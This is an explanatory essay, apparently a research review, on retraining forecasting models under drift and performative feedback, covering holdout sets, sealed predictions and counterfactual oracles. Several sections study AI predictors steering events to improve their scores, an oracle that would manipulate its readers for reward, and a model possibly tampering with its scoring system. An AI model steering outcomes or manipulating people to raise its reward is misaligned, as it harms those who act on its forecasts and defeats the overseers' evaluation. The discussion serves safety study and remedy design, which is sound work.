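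The method doesn't work unless the old and new inputs overlap, which is a particular problem for language models. A classifier could easily tell this year's news articles from last year's by their names and dates, so the two sets would have almost no inputs in common. The operator could replace each article with a few features, such as the level of inflation and the type of question, but the method would then count any change in the omitted details as mapping drift.

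*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) tries to locate the drift more precisely by searching for the smallest set of inputs whose effect on the forecast has to change to recover the lost performance. In tests on partly artificial data where the changed inputs were known, it found them far more reliably than the other methods tested.

### Comparing old and new models on the same cases

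Loss can also rise because the questions have become harder. When the true chance falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected squared error of even a perfect forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.24. Loss can also fall when a predictor is outdated. If the true chance rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the predictor still forecasts 0.8, its expected squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.10 even though its mapping is now wrong.

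A change in the mix of questions can also make a predictor's scores worse. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance but 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. If a forecasting site starts asking more questions about close elections, scores will get worse even if the predictor is not stale.

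Testing old and new models on the same cases can show which kind of staleness a predictor has. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) did this for eight language tasks by keeping the test period fixed and changing the year of the training labels. Older labels lowered scores by up to 40 F1 points over five years for identifying a politician's party from a tweet, but by as little as 1 point for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* used a similar comparison for missing facts. On the same questions from late 2024, about events before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. The two models scored about equally on later questions that neither could have memorized.

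Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) ran the largest study of this kind, *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*. They used the claims of more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 medical outcomes over the next three months. For each outcome and year from 2015 to 2020, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on new cases from the current year. They counted a shift if the newer model was clearly better.

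They found a shift across the whole population in 98 of 1,010 tasks, or 9.7%. Of these, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted health care. They also tried the common method of checking whether last year's model performed worse this year. This check flagged 72 tasks, but in 35 of them the newer model was not clearly better. The check also missed 61 of the 98 shifts. For example, the 2019 model for predicting colonoscopies did better in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still.

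Ji and colleagues used an algorithm to search for patients on whom the older model did worse, and found a shift in at least one subgroup in 93.0% of tasks. With so many patients, the algorithm could detect shifts affecting only a few of them, so a detected shift doesn't necessarily mean the model needed replacing. The algorithm could also use the outcome to define a subgroup, such as people aged 45 to 50 who turned out to have cancer, so an operator could not always identify the members in advance.

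The 9.7% may also be too low for predictors whose exact probabilities matter. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. If every patient's risk halved, last year's model would still rank them correctly, but all its probabilities would be double what they should be.

### Which of the shifts changed the mapping

Ji and colleagues investigated the causes of several shifts, and two were clear cases of mapping drift. One involved consultations for patients in hospital. Among patients with congestive heart failure, the share with a claim for a consultation in the next three months fell from 7.5% in 2018 to 1.8% in 2019. The share of patients with heart failure hardly changed, so input shift can't explain the fall. It happened because Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had stopped paying for these consultations.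 Among Medicare patients the rate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, while among others it stayed at 0.4%.

The model's inputs did not include Medicare status, although heart failure was much more common among Medicare patients. Adding it would not have been enough, because the rate among Medicare patients had itself fallen. A language model given the new payment rule might have forecast that fall without any new outcome data.

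The other case was nursing care in 2016. Among patients who had left a nursing facility in the past 30 days, the share who received nursing care in the next three months rose from 16% to 55%, even though such patients were no more common than before. Ji and colleagues suggest that hospitals faced larger penalties for readmitting patients and so sent more severe cases to nursing facilities.

Knowing which inputs had changed did not make the old model easy to repair. For consultations, last year's model had an AUC of 0.741 and the new one had 0.760. Adjusting the old model's probabilities for patients with the affected conditions lowered its AUC to 0.712, and training it without the unstable inputs lowered its AUC to 0.705.

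In a third case, laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function, and the results appeared under a new name. A patient with failing kidneys who would have had a low result under the old name in 2017 often had no such result in 2018. This change in record-keeping altered the mapping to the recorded outcome without any change in the patients' health. When Ji and colleagues combined the old and new names into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models performed equally well.

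The pandemic year is harder to classify. Patients saw doctors less often, so their records showed fewer diagnoses even when they were just as ill. Ji and colleagues treat this as a change in how illness appears in the inputs, but it can also change the chance of an outcome for patients with a given record. They tried three repairs on a model that predicted headaches: using a longer medical history, relying mainly on prescriptions, and filling in missing records. None closed the gap between the 2019 and 2020 models.

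### Using labels to audit without training

An audit measures a predictor against outcomes without training it on them. The two-step test, however, refits a copy of the predictor on current outcomes, so an operator who wants to keep those outcomes out of the predictor has to discard the copy after measuring the error.

Outcomes can still affect which predictor people use, even if no version trained on them, because an operator might audit eight versions and keep the one with the best score. Paleka and colleagues describe how choosing the top scorer can reward overconfidence. Many political questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of doing very well on all of these questions, while one who allowed for both results would probably have finished in the middle. Paleka and colleagues recommend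 testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the ranking.

Selection can also favour predictors that influence events. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner had to predict two random numbers, and the most accurate forecast for both was zero. A forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, which reduced later errors. Repeated copying of the best-scoring learners, not ordinary training, led many of them to exploit this. An operator who keeps replacing low-scoring predictors with copies of high-scoring ones is running a slower version of the same process. The audit won't detect the problem, because a forecast that makes itself true passes.

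Choosing among eight versions can convey at most three bits of information about the outcomes (log₂ 8), far less than training on thousands of labels could. But if one version's forecasts already steer events in its favour, a single choice is enough to put that version into use.

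## How training outcomes come to carry the predictor's influence

A predictor's influence reaches its training labels in four steps. The predictor issues a forecast, someone acts on it before the event resolves, the action changes the chance of the outcome, and a developer uses the recorded outcome as a training target. If any step doesn't happen, the labels don't reflect that influence.

A forecast that stays sealed until the event is over can't affect the outcome, because nobody can act on it. People can also see a forecast without acting on it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a risk score for heart surgery that doctors can use to tell patients their prospects without using it to decide whether to operate. Even when people do act on a forecast, the action may not affect the outcome, as when someone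 takes an umbrella because rain is forecast. And a forecast made after the event has resolved, as in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, comes too late to affect it.

People may act on a different forecast from the one the developer scores. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that people who want an answer will probably ask the same question several times, perhaps in different words. If a developer hides the answer it scores and publishes another, the predictor can still influence the outcome through the published answer.

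### Two mappings

The uninfluenced mapping, f_t(x), is the chance of the outcome given the inputs x when nobody uses a forecast. The influenced mapping, g_t(x, q), is the chance when people act on a forecast q, where q is the stated probability that the event will happen. If forecasts have no effect, g_t equals f_t whatever q is. Once a predictor is in use and gives the forecast q(x), the recorded outcomes follow

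p_t(y=1|x) = g_t(x, q(x))

The outcome mapping can change because the world has changed or because the predictor has. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call forecasts that affect their own outcomes "performative". They note that developers who ignore this effect see it as an ordinary shift in the data and usually respond by retraining.

Forecasts can change the inputs as well as the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Customers may also change their payment patterns to get a better score, so the patterns in the bank's old records stop being reliable. The two examples below involve only effects on the outcome.

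### A forecast that helps to make itself true

Suppose a central bank's new governor would raise rates at 40% of high-inflation meetings if nobody published a forecast, so f is 0.4. When someone publishes a forecast q, investors prepare for what it predicts, and the bank is reluctant to surprise them. Suppose the chance of a rise is then

g(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q

*Price as Focal Point* (2026) calls interest-rate expectations the clearest case of self-fulfilling forecasts in finance, because the market participants who watch the forecast also largely determine the outcome. That claim is too strong for a rate decision, which a committee makes, though the committee may still want to avoid upsetting the markets.

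The 0.5 in the formula is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured how much language models' forecasts change real events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for research on self-fulfilling forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes as future work.

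The old predictor still forecasts 0.8, as it learned under the previous governor. When its operator publishes that forecast, the bank raises rates at 70% of meetings. Naive updating means refitting the predictor to these outcomes as if the forecast had not affected them, so the new forecast is 0.70. Publishing 0.70 leads to rises at 65% of meetings, and the next forecast is 0.65. Each update halves the distance to 0.6, where updating no longer changes the forecast because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

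This predictor would look perfectly calibrated in an audit, because the bank raises rates at 60% of the meetings for which the predictor forecasts 0.6. But without a forecast, the bank would raise rates at only 40% of those meetings. Naive updating has halved the predictor's initial error of 0.4 about the new governor, but more outcomes of the same kind will not remove the rest.

Whether 0.6 is the wrong answer depends on the question. An investor who wants to know what will happen once everyone has seen the forecast should want 0.6. If the operator published 0.4 instead, the bank would raise rates at half the meetings and the forecast would look too low. But someone who wants to know how the governor behaves without the forecast, or whether publishing it does harm, needs 0.4.

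Mixing influenced and uninfluenced labels doesn't solve the problem. If half of the meetings in each round had no published forecast and the developer pooled all the outcomes, repeated updates would bring the forecast to about 0.47. This is too high for meetings without a published forecast and too low for meetings where the operator publishes it, because the bank would then raise rates 53% of the time.

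### A forecast that helps to prevent what it predicts

Suppose that patients of a certain kind have a 50% risk of falling ill if doctors don't treat them and a 10% risk if they do. Doctors see a predicted risk q and treat that share of the patients. The share who fall ill is then

g(q) = 0.5(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.5 − 0.4q

A predictor trained before doctors had any forecasts gives the correct untreated risk of 50%. Doctors treat half the patients, and 30% fall ill. A developer who refits the predictor to these outcomes gets a forecast of 30%. Doctors then treat fewer patients, 38% fall ill, and the next forecast is 38%. The forecasts go up and down by less each time and settle near 36%.

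The predictor again passes an audit, although it now understates the untreated risk by 14 percentage points. Patients are also worse off, with 36% falling ill after the updates compared with 30% under the original forecast. Yet the expected squared error has improved from 0.25 to 0.23, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would count the updates as a success.

Liley and colleagues analyse this process in general. The first score estimates the risk when doctors have no score. The developer fits the second score to outcomes that occurred after doctors acted on the first, so it estimates the risk when doctors have the first score. Once the second score replaces the first, doctors no longer see the first score, so the second score estimates the risk under conditions that no longer hold.

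In one example, a score for predicting emergency hospital admissions correctly treats a certain drug as raising the risk. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug. If the developer then fits a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is. Flu vaccination can similarly make the risk of flu look so low that vaccination seems unnecessary.

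They prove that repeated naive updating can end in two ways if the underlying risks stay the same, each round has new patients, the model fits perfectly and higher scores lead to larger interventions. The scores may converge to a value at which they "predict their own effect", as in the example above. If doctors respond too sharply, the scores end up alternating between two values. For instance, doctors might treat nobody with a predicted risk below 20% and everybody with a risk of 50% or more, with the share rising evenly in between. A forecast of 50% would then lead to an illness rate of 10%, and a forecast of 10% to a rate of 50%, so naive updating would keep switching between the two.

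Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse results in use. Stakeholders who compare the results might therefore reject the better method.

The predictor's influence on outcomes is easy to mistake for mapping drift. In the patient example, refitting a copy of the original predictor to current outcomes would lower its error, even though all the facts were current and neither the disease nor the treatment had changed. According to Liley and colleagues, naive updating treats errors caused by interventions as if they came from drift in the underlying system. They argue that developers generally need to observe the inputs more often to tell the two apart, so that they can see what changed after doctors received the score.

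Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study a similar loop at German job centres. A model predicts who will be unemployed for a long time, and the centres offer training to people at high risk, which can make the prediction false. They prove limits on how inaccurate a model can be when developers train it on a sample affected by its forecasts and then use it on a wider population. The limits become looser, and so guarantee less, as the forecasts change more people's outcomes. In the worst case, outcomes in the sample move towards the forecasts while outcomes in the population move away from them, and the model looks much more accurate in training than it is in the population.

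### Where repeated updating leads

Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor performatively stable if refitting it to the outcomes it helped to produce gives the same predictor back. The forecasts of 0.6 and 36% are stable in this sense. They prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable predictor if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the distribution of cases can move for each unit of change in the predictor. The loss curves by at least γ as the predictor's settings change, and its slope changes at a rate of at most β. For squared error on a single probability, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. This means that a change of 0.1 in the forecast must change the chance of the event by less than 0.1. In the bank example it changes the chance by 0.05, and five updates are enough to bring the forecast within 0.01 of 0.6.

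Stronger influence can create several stable points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all stable. If the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, naive updating will typically move a forecast that starts a little below 0.6 down to 0.1, and one that starts a little above it up to 0.9. The predictor's initial error could then decide whether the bank fails.

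The condition also fails when people act on a threshold, because a tiny change in the forecast can cause a large change in the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% makes the true risk 20%, and any other forecast makes it 90%, so no forecast is accurate. Naive updating would make the forecast alternate between 90% and 20%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) makes the general point that a self-defeating forecast may have no correct value.

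Thresholds like this are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, which offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

Farina and Perdomo show that stability is still possible if the operator chooses at random among several versions of the predictor. The versions can come from any learning method with "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single predictor in hindsight. No single predictor would then have done noticeably better on the resulting outcomes, however people respond to the forecasts. By contrast, a single stable predictor may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, which means that researchers know of no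 efficient method.

This approach could require a developer to deploy a great many versions. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers reduce the number so that it grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. This helps a company that collects plenty of data every day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

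A stable result can still be terrible. In the intensive care example, small updates would keep the forecast close to 70%, raising it whenever it fell to the threshold and lowering it whenever it rose above. The mix of care is stable when two-sevenths of patients get extra care, because the overall death rate is then 70%, which matches the forecasts. If every patient got extra care, the death rate would be 20%.

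### Recovering the strength of the influence

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows how to measure the influence when it has the simple form used in the bank example. The first three forecasts were 0.8, 0.70 and 0.65. The second change was half the size of the first, so the influence has a strength of 0.5. The constant is therefore 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, and the stable point is 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A developer could work this out after two updates instead of waiting for the forecasts to settle.

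But the calculation can't recover the uninfluenced chance of 0.4, because someone published a forecast before every meeting in the data. The 0.3 is the chance of a rise after a published forecast of zero, not the chance when nobody publishes a forecast.

Mapping drift would also make the calculation wrong. Suppose the bank becomes more cautious between the two updates, so that the chance of a rise is now 0.2 + 0.5q. The forecasts are then 0.8, 0.70 and 0.55. The same calculation gives a strength of 1.5 and a stable point of 1.0, but the true stable point is 0.4. Hardt acknowledges that a developer can't isolate the influence from successive updates if the environment also changes, unless the developer knows something about how it changes. A developer who is retraining because of suspected drift is in this situation.

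Hardt's main result is more optimistic. If outcomes depend at least slightly on something other than the predictor, such as the quality of a video, retraining can recover that signal even when the predictor's influence is much stronger. For this to work, the developer has to penalize large predictions or rescale the predictions after each round. This recovers the signal's relative strength across cases, but not its absolute size.

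This may be enough for ranking videos, but a forecaster needs the absolute size. With a penalty of 0.5 in Hardt's formula, the bank forecast would settle at 0.3, and if that forecast were published, the bank would raise rates at 45% of meetings. Even the ranking can be wrong if forecasts influence some cases more than others. Suppose a second bank raises rates with probability 0.4 + 0.1q. Its constant is higher than the first bank's 0.3, but without a penalty its forecast settles at 0.44, below the first bank's 0.6.

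### Biased labels and rewards for steering

So far, none of the predictors in these examples has had an incentive to favor one outcome over another. The labels were biased because people had acted on the forecasts, and this would happen under any training method that used those labels. An incentive to steer events is a separate harm that arises only if training or selection rewards a forecast for its effect on the outcome.

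The bank example shows the difference. The table gives the expected squared error of four published forecasts.

| Published forecast | Chance of a rate rise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The best-scoring forecast is 1.0, although the bank raises rates only 80% of the time when the operator publishes it. It scores best because publishing it makes the outcome easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively optimal and prove that it is close to the stable forecast only when the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough.

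Whether training moves the predictor towards 0.6 or 1.0 depends on what the method counts as an effect of the forecast. If p is the chance of a rise, the slope of the expected squared error as the forecast q changes is

2(q − p) + (1 − 2q) · dp/dq

The term 2(q − p) pulls the forecast towards the observed frequency, and the remaining term comes from the forecast's effect on the event. At a forecast of 0.6, the first term is zero and the second is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, so raising the forecast further would lower the error.

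Ordinary supervised training treats the recorded outcome as fixed and only moves the prediction towards the outcome's frequency. The gradient method that Perdomo and colleagues analyse does the same, so it ends at the stable point. These methods produce bias without rewarding the predictor for steering outcomes.

Reinforcement learning can reward steering if the developer publishes each forecast and then rewards the model for that forecast's score. Forecasts of 1.0 would score better than forecasts of 0.6, so training would make forecasts of 1.0 more common. The developer could instead wait for the event to resolve, have the model make a new forecast from the old inputs, and reward only that one. The published forecast would still have influenced the outcome, but the new forecast would not be rewarded for influencing it.

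Selection also favors predictors that steer outcomes, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Paleka and colleagues note that developers are likely to keep using whichever forecasting models perform best. If a company keeps the predictor with the best live score, one that always predicts 1.0 will beat one that predicts 0.6.

### What gradient training rewards

Researchers have argued about whether ordinary gradient training is safe in this respect. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, proposed keeping a forecast in a protected system until an independent process had produced the label. A simple program would then measure the distance between the forecast and the label. Wei Dai argued that this would rule out self-confirming forecasts.

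In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the program is a physical system that the predictor might find a way to affect. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that gradient descent would not train a model to do this. A model might still learn to do it, but that would be a problem of inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained model pursues the goal its training rewarded. Wei Dai then withdrew the claim that the proposal rules out this behaviour.

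A commenter called Ofer described a learning method that erases a model whenever it fails a task and leaves it unchanged whenever it succeeds. After a very long time, the surviving model would be one that succeeds at every later task, including by using its earlier answers to make later tasks easier. Wei Dai pointed out that gradient descent works differently, because the gradient from one forecast pushes against any change that makes that forecast worse to help later ones. Ofer agreed, but maintained that the argument applies to evolutionary methods. Evan Hubinger made the same point about population-based training, which copies the models that perform best over time.

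Hubinger and Wei Dai disagreed about what a gradient-trained model might learn by itself. Hubinger thought training might more easily find a model that cares about its future forecasts. Wei Dai doubted this and expected further training to remove such a tendency. The thread contains no experiments, so the question remains open, but it gives good reason to treat selection among live predictors as riskier than gradient training on recorded outcomes.

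Rubi and Johannes explain why training on historical data doesn't determine whether a model takes its own influence into account either. No past event in the data depended on the predictor's forecast, so a model that ignores its influence and one that accounts for it would fit the data equally well, but they could behave differently once people start to act on their forecasts. Hudson likewise lists this kind of generalisation as a way steering can arise without being deliberately rewarded. Another is for a model to choose its forecast by searching for the highest expected score. In the intensive care example, such a search would choose a forecast of exactly 70%. No patient would then get extra care, and 90% would die.

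### Training predictors against each other

Hudson tested a way to remove the reward for steering. In a small simulated world, a decision-maker chose among eight actions using a model's predictions of each action's outcome. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering by including the predictions' effect on the decision in the gradient. The model became accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because it steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

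The remedy was to score each prediction relative to a competing one. A predictor that makes the world easier to predict also improves its competitor's score, so it gains no advantage. Under this zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

Hudson then tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. One method simply removed the decision from the gradient, which is like training on historical data. Zero-sum training against an identical copy had almost the same effect. Training two slightly different predictions against each other reduced steering faster and further, perhaps because the more accurate prediction gained from having its action chosen.

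These experiments show that a reward for steering can do damage and that developers can remove it, at least in a toy world. They don't show that ordinary training creates such a reward, because Hudson built it in. Zero-sum scoring doesn't remove the bias in labels that the predictor has influenced. If two predictors competed in the bank example and the operator published their average forecast, neither would gain by pushing it towards 1.0, but both could settle at 0.6 instead of 0.4, the value without their influence.

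### Outcomes reported in fresh text

Training only on recent documents, with no outcome labels, does not avoid these problems, because news articles report outcomes. Suppose many articles contain a sentence that begins "With inflation still high, the central bank on Wednesday". The next word may be "raised" or "left". Continued pre-training teaches the model to predict that word, so the model learns how often the bank raises rates when inflation is high. If the predictor's published forecast of 0.8 led the bank to raise rates at 70% of meetings, and the articles reflect this, the model will learn a probability close to 0.70, which is naive updating.

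A model usually learns this less directly from text than from labels. An article's headline may already give the decision, so the model can predict the word "raised" without forecasting anything. Newspapers may also write more about surprising decisions than about expected ones. But the model still learns the outcomes. Xu and colleagues call it "parametric leakage" when a model's training text includes the answers to a forecasting test. They treat it as a problem for evaluation, but the same text can also carry the effects of the predictor's earlier forecasts.

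Removing text written by AI would not solve this. Hardt analyses language models that train repeatedly on a mixture of their own output and fresh text from elsewhere. If a fixed share, however small, of each round's text is fresh, the model converges to the patterns of the fresh text. With 10% fresh text, for example, the gap between the model and those patterns shrinks by a tenth each round. The result assumes that the fresh text doesn't depend on the model. In the bank example, even if human reporters wrote every article, the share reporting a rate rise would still depend on the published forecast. Adding the model's own text to the mixture would slow the updates, but they would still end at 0.6.

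Next-word training treats the text as fixed, so it passes on this bias without rewarding the model for steering. The design by Bengio and colleagues has a similar limit, because later training data can include events that the earlier predictor influenced.

A document's date helps show whether it is clean. Anything written before the predictor issued its forecast can't carry that forecast's influence. A document written between the forecast and the event can't report the outcome, but it may contain reactions to the forecast, such as a speech in which the governor tries to correct investors' expectations. After the event, even articles on other subjects may reveal what happened. A developer who removed every story about the April rate decision would probably still have a May article on mortgage costs that mentions the rise.

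## Current outcome labels without the predictor's influence

A developer correcting mapping drift usually needs recent outcome labels, which can come from events that the predictor's forecasts didn't affect. The developer can withhold forecasts in some cases, or seal them until the outcome is known. Past events on which nobody consulted the predictor can also supply labels, and prediction market prices can sometimes stand in for outcomes. But if the predictor's published forecasts have to be accurate, they must also account for how people react to them, which labels from unaffected events can't show.

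### Withholding forecasts at random

A holdout set is a random sample of cases for which the predictor issues no forecast. In the earlier example of patients with a 50% untreated risk, doctors would get no forecasts for the holdout patients, and about half of those patients would fall ill. Their outcomes follow the uninfluenced mapping f_t, so the developer can safely refit the predictor to those outcomes.

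*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) compares this strategy with never updating a medical risk score and with naive updating. It also considers any other method whose scores stay somewhat biased no matter how many patients there are. The benchmark is an ideal developer who gets outcomes unaffected by the score without withholding it from anyone.

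The influenced outcomes alone don't determine f_t. In the patient example, 30% of patients fell ill after doctors saw a forecast of 50% and treated half of them. The illness rate would also be 30% if the risk were 40% without treatment and 20% with it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that f_t can remain uncertain even if the developer knows exactly how the benefit of a score depends on its accuracy.

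Even if the hospital records who got treatment, refitting the predictor to patients who had a score but no treatment isn't enough. One problem is that f_t describes normal care without the score, which includes treatment for some patients. Another is that doctors notice things that aren't among the predictor's inputs. Suppose half the patients with the same inputs are frail, with an untreated risk of 70%, and the other half are robust, with an untreated risk of 30%. If doctors treat the frail ones, the untreated patients have a risk of only 30%, and a predictor fitted to them will give 30% for the whole group instead of 50%.

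A developer could try to correct for this by estimating the risk with and without treatment and asking doctors how often they would treat such patients without a score. But if doctors treat everyone with a high score, the records contain no untreated patients with those inputs. Frailty complicates this correction too, because the score affects which patients doctors treat, and therefore the mix of frail and robust patients in the treated and untreated groups. The correction can work if doctors' decisions are partly random, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that the randomness has to be substantial.

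Some hospitals may already have a usable holdout set. If some doctors choose not to use the score, their patients' outcomes follow f_t, provided the patients and the doctors' habits are typical.

### What a holdout set costs

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues measure cost by the number of illnesses that doctors would have prevented with a perfect, up-to-date score. Suppose N patients arrive each year and the developer updates the score k times a year, using n held-out patients each time. Leaving out constants, their upper limit on the yearly cost is roughly

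kn + N/n + N/k

The first term is the loss to the held-out patients. The second comes from fitting each score to only n patients, and the third from drift between updates. If n and k are both about N^(1/3), each term is about N^(2/3), and no other choice makes the total grow more slowly. With a million patients a year, the developer would hold out 100 patients for each of 100 updates, or 1% of all patients.

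If the population grows eightfold, this cost only quadruples, whereas the cost of never updating or of naive updating grows at least in proportion to the population. Never updating fails because the mapping drifts away from the score. Naive updating fails because an accurate score helps doctors prevent more illness, so the recorded outcomes are further from f_t when the developer next refits the score.

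The slower growth depends on updating more often as the population grows. On a fixed schedule, the holdout strategy's cost also grows in proportion to the population, because more people use the score while it goes out of date. Even then, with a suitable holdout size and frequent enough updates, its cost approaches that of the ideal developer, while the costs of the other strategies remain higher.

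These results assume that the mapping changes substantially but gradually, that patients are independent and arrive at a steady rate, and that a score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. They also assume that the cost of an inaccurate score is proportional to its squared error, although some of the results need only a looser relationship. If the model is too simple to represent the true risks, the cost grows in proportion to the population even with a holdout set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout set would generally still have a lower cost than the alternatives.

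An abrupt change, such as a new central bank governor, breaks the assumption of gradual drift. The score is then not guaranteed to be accurate just after the change, though the next holdout set can correct it. The proof also assumes that the developer can use each outcome by the next update. With 100 updates a year, each outcome would have to be available within four days, which is impossible for an illness that takes months to appear.

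### Pre-eclampsia

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors can give high-risk women aspirin to lower that risk, so naive updating would make these women look safer than they are.

The example has about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, after which the developer refits the score. One method gives a best holdout size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the pregnancies. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, gives 13,313, or 3.3%. The expected number of cases is almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little. Holding out slightly too many women is safer than holding out too few, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when the set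 is too small.

The figures are rough because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues didn't have the original patient data and used artificial data designed to resemble it. Their formula also overstates the benefit of treatment. It multiplies the risk of treated women by 0.37, but in the trial they cite, aspirin reduced the risk to 63% of its untreated level.

One objection to a holdout set is that doctors would withhold a useful score from some women. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout set confines the harm to a small group, while the score would become inaccurate for everyone without one. On their figures, the smaller holdout set would lead to about 17 to 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia, a range that reflects the paper's two estimates of the risk without a score.

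This is a good argument about totals, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is fair to the women in the holdout set, who may not be pregnant again after the better score arrives. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, doctors will have to use a worse one. They consider holdout sets easier to justify for less serious conditions, such as tooth decay, where ordinary care already works well.

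Doctors may also learn how the score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. A hospital could prevent this by having different doctors treat the two groups. This separation is harder with public events, because investors who have seen forecasts for several meetings can guess the predictor's forecast for the next one.

Public events also provide far fewer cases. An operator that withheld its forecasts for two of a central bank's eight meetings each year would need ten years to collect twenty uninfluenced labels, even if inflation were high throughout. Twenty labels are enough to detect a large change in the mapping, but to measure it precisely, the operator would have to pool meetings from many banks or withhold most of its forecasts.

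### Sealed predictions

A sealed prediction provides the same kind of label as a holdout set, but the predictor also makes a forecast, which stays hidden until someone has recorded the outcome. The developer can then score the forecast the predictor made from the information available at the time.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) base a design called the counterfactual oracle on this idea. An oracle is an AI system that acts only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is extremely capable and would manipulate its readers if this increased its reward, so they reward it only for answers that nobody reads.

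When someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure". The answer then goes only to an automated system, which waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to an answer equal to the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected outcome in the event of an erasure, when its answer can't affect F. In the interest-rate example, the best answer is 0.4. Forecasts of 0.6 and 1.0, which naive updating and steering would produce, both score worse.

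*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a diagram of causes and effects. A published answer can still change the world, but that change cannot affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to cause it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network to predict their profits. If the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, each company made a fixed profit. If the forecast was published, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. Naive updating on the results of published forecasts would eventually have produced a forecast of 10.5 for this company,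 which is accurate once published but far from the 6 it would have made without a published forecast.

The design also requires that users not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its best answer is what will happen after they have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss two copies of their own design, but the same problem would arise if users consulted a rival company's model or the predictor's own published forecast from the week before. Similar forecasts would then influence the label, even though the sealed one would not.

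The event must also go ahead without the answer. If doctors ask whether a new treatment will work and then don't try it because the answer was erased, there is no outcome to score.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes making erasures happen only in the simulated world the system uses for planning. Real users then always get an answer, but the system gets no new labels that are free of its influence. If the governor has changed, the system's estimate of what would happen without a forecast may be out of date, and there will be no outcomes from meetings with sealed forecasts to correct it.

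### Random selection and continued learning

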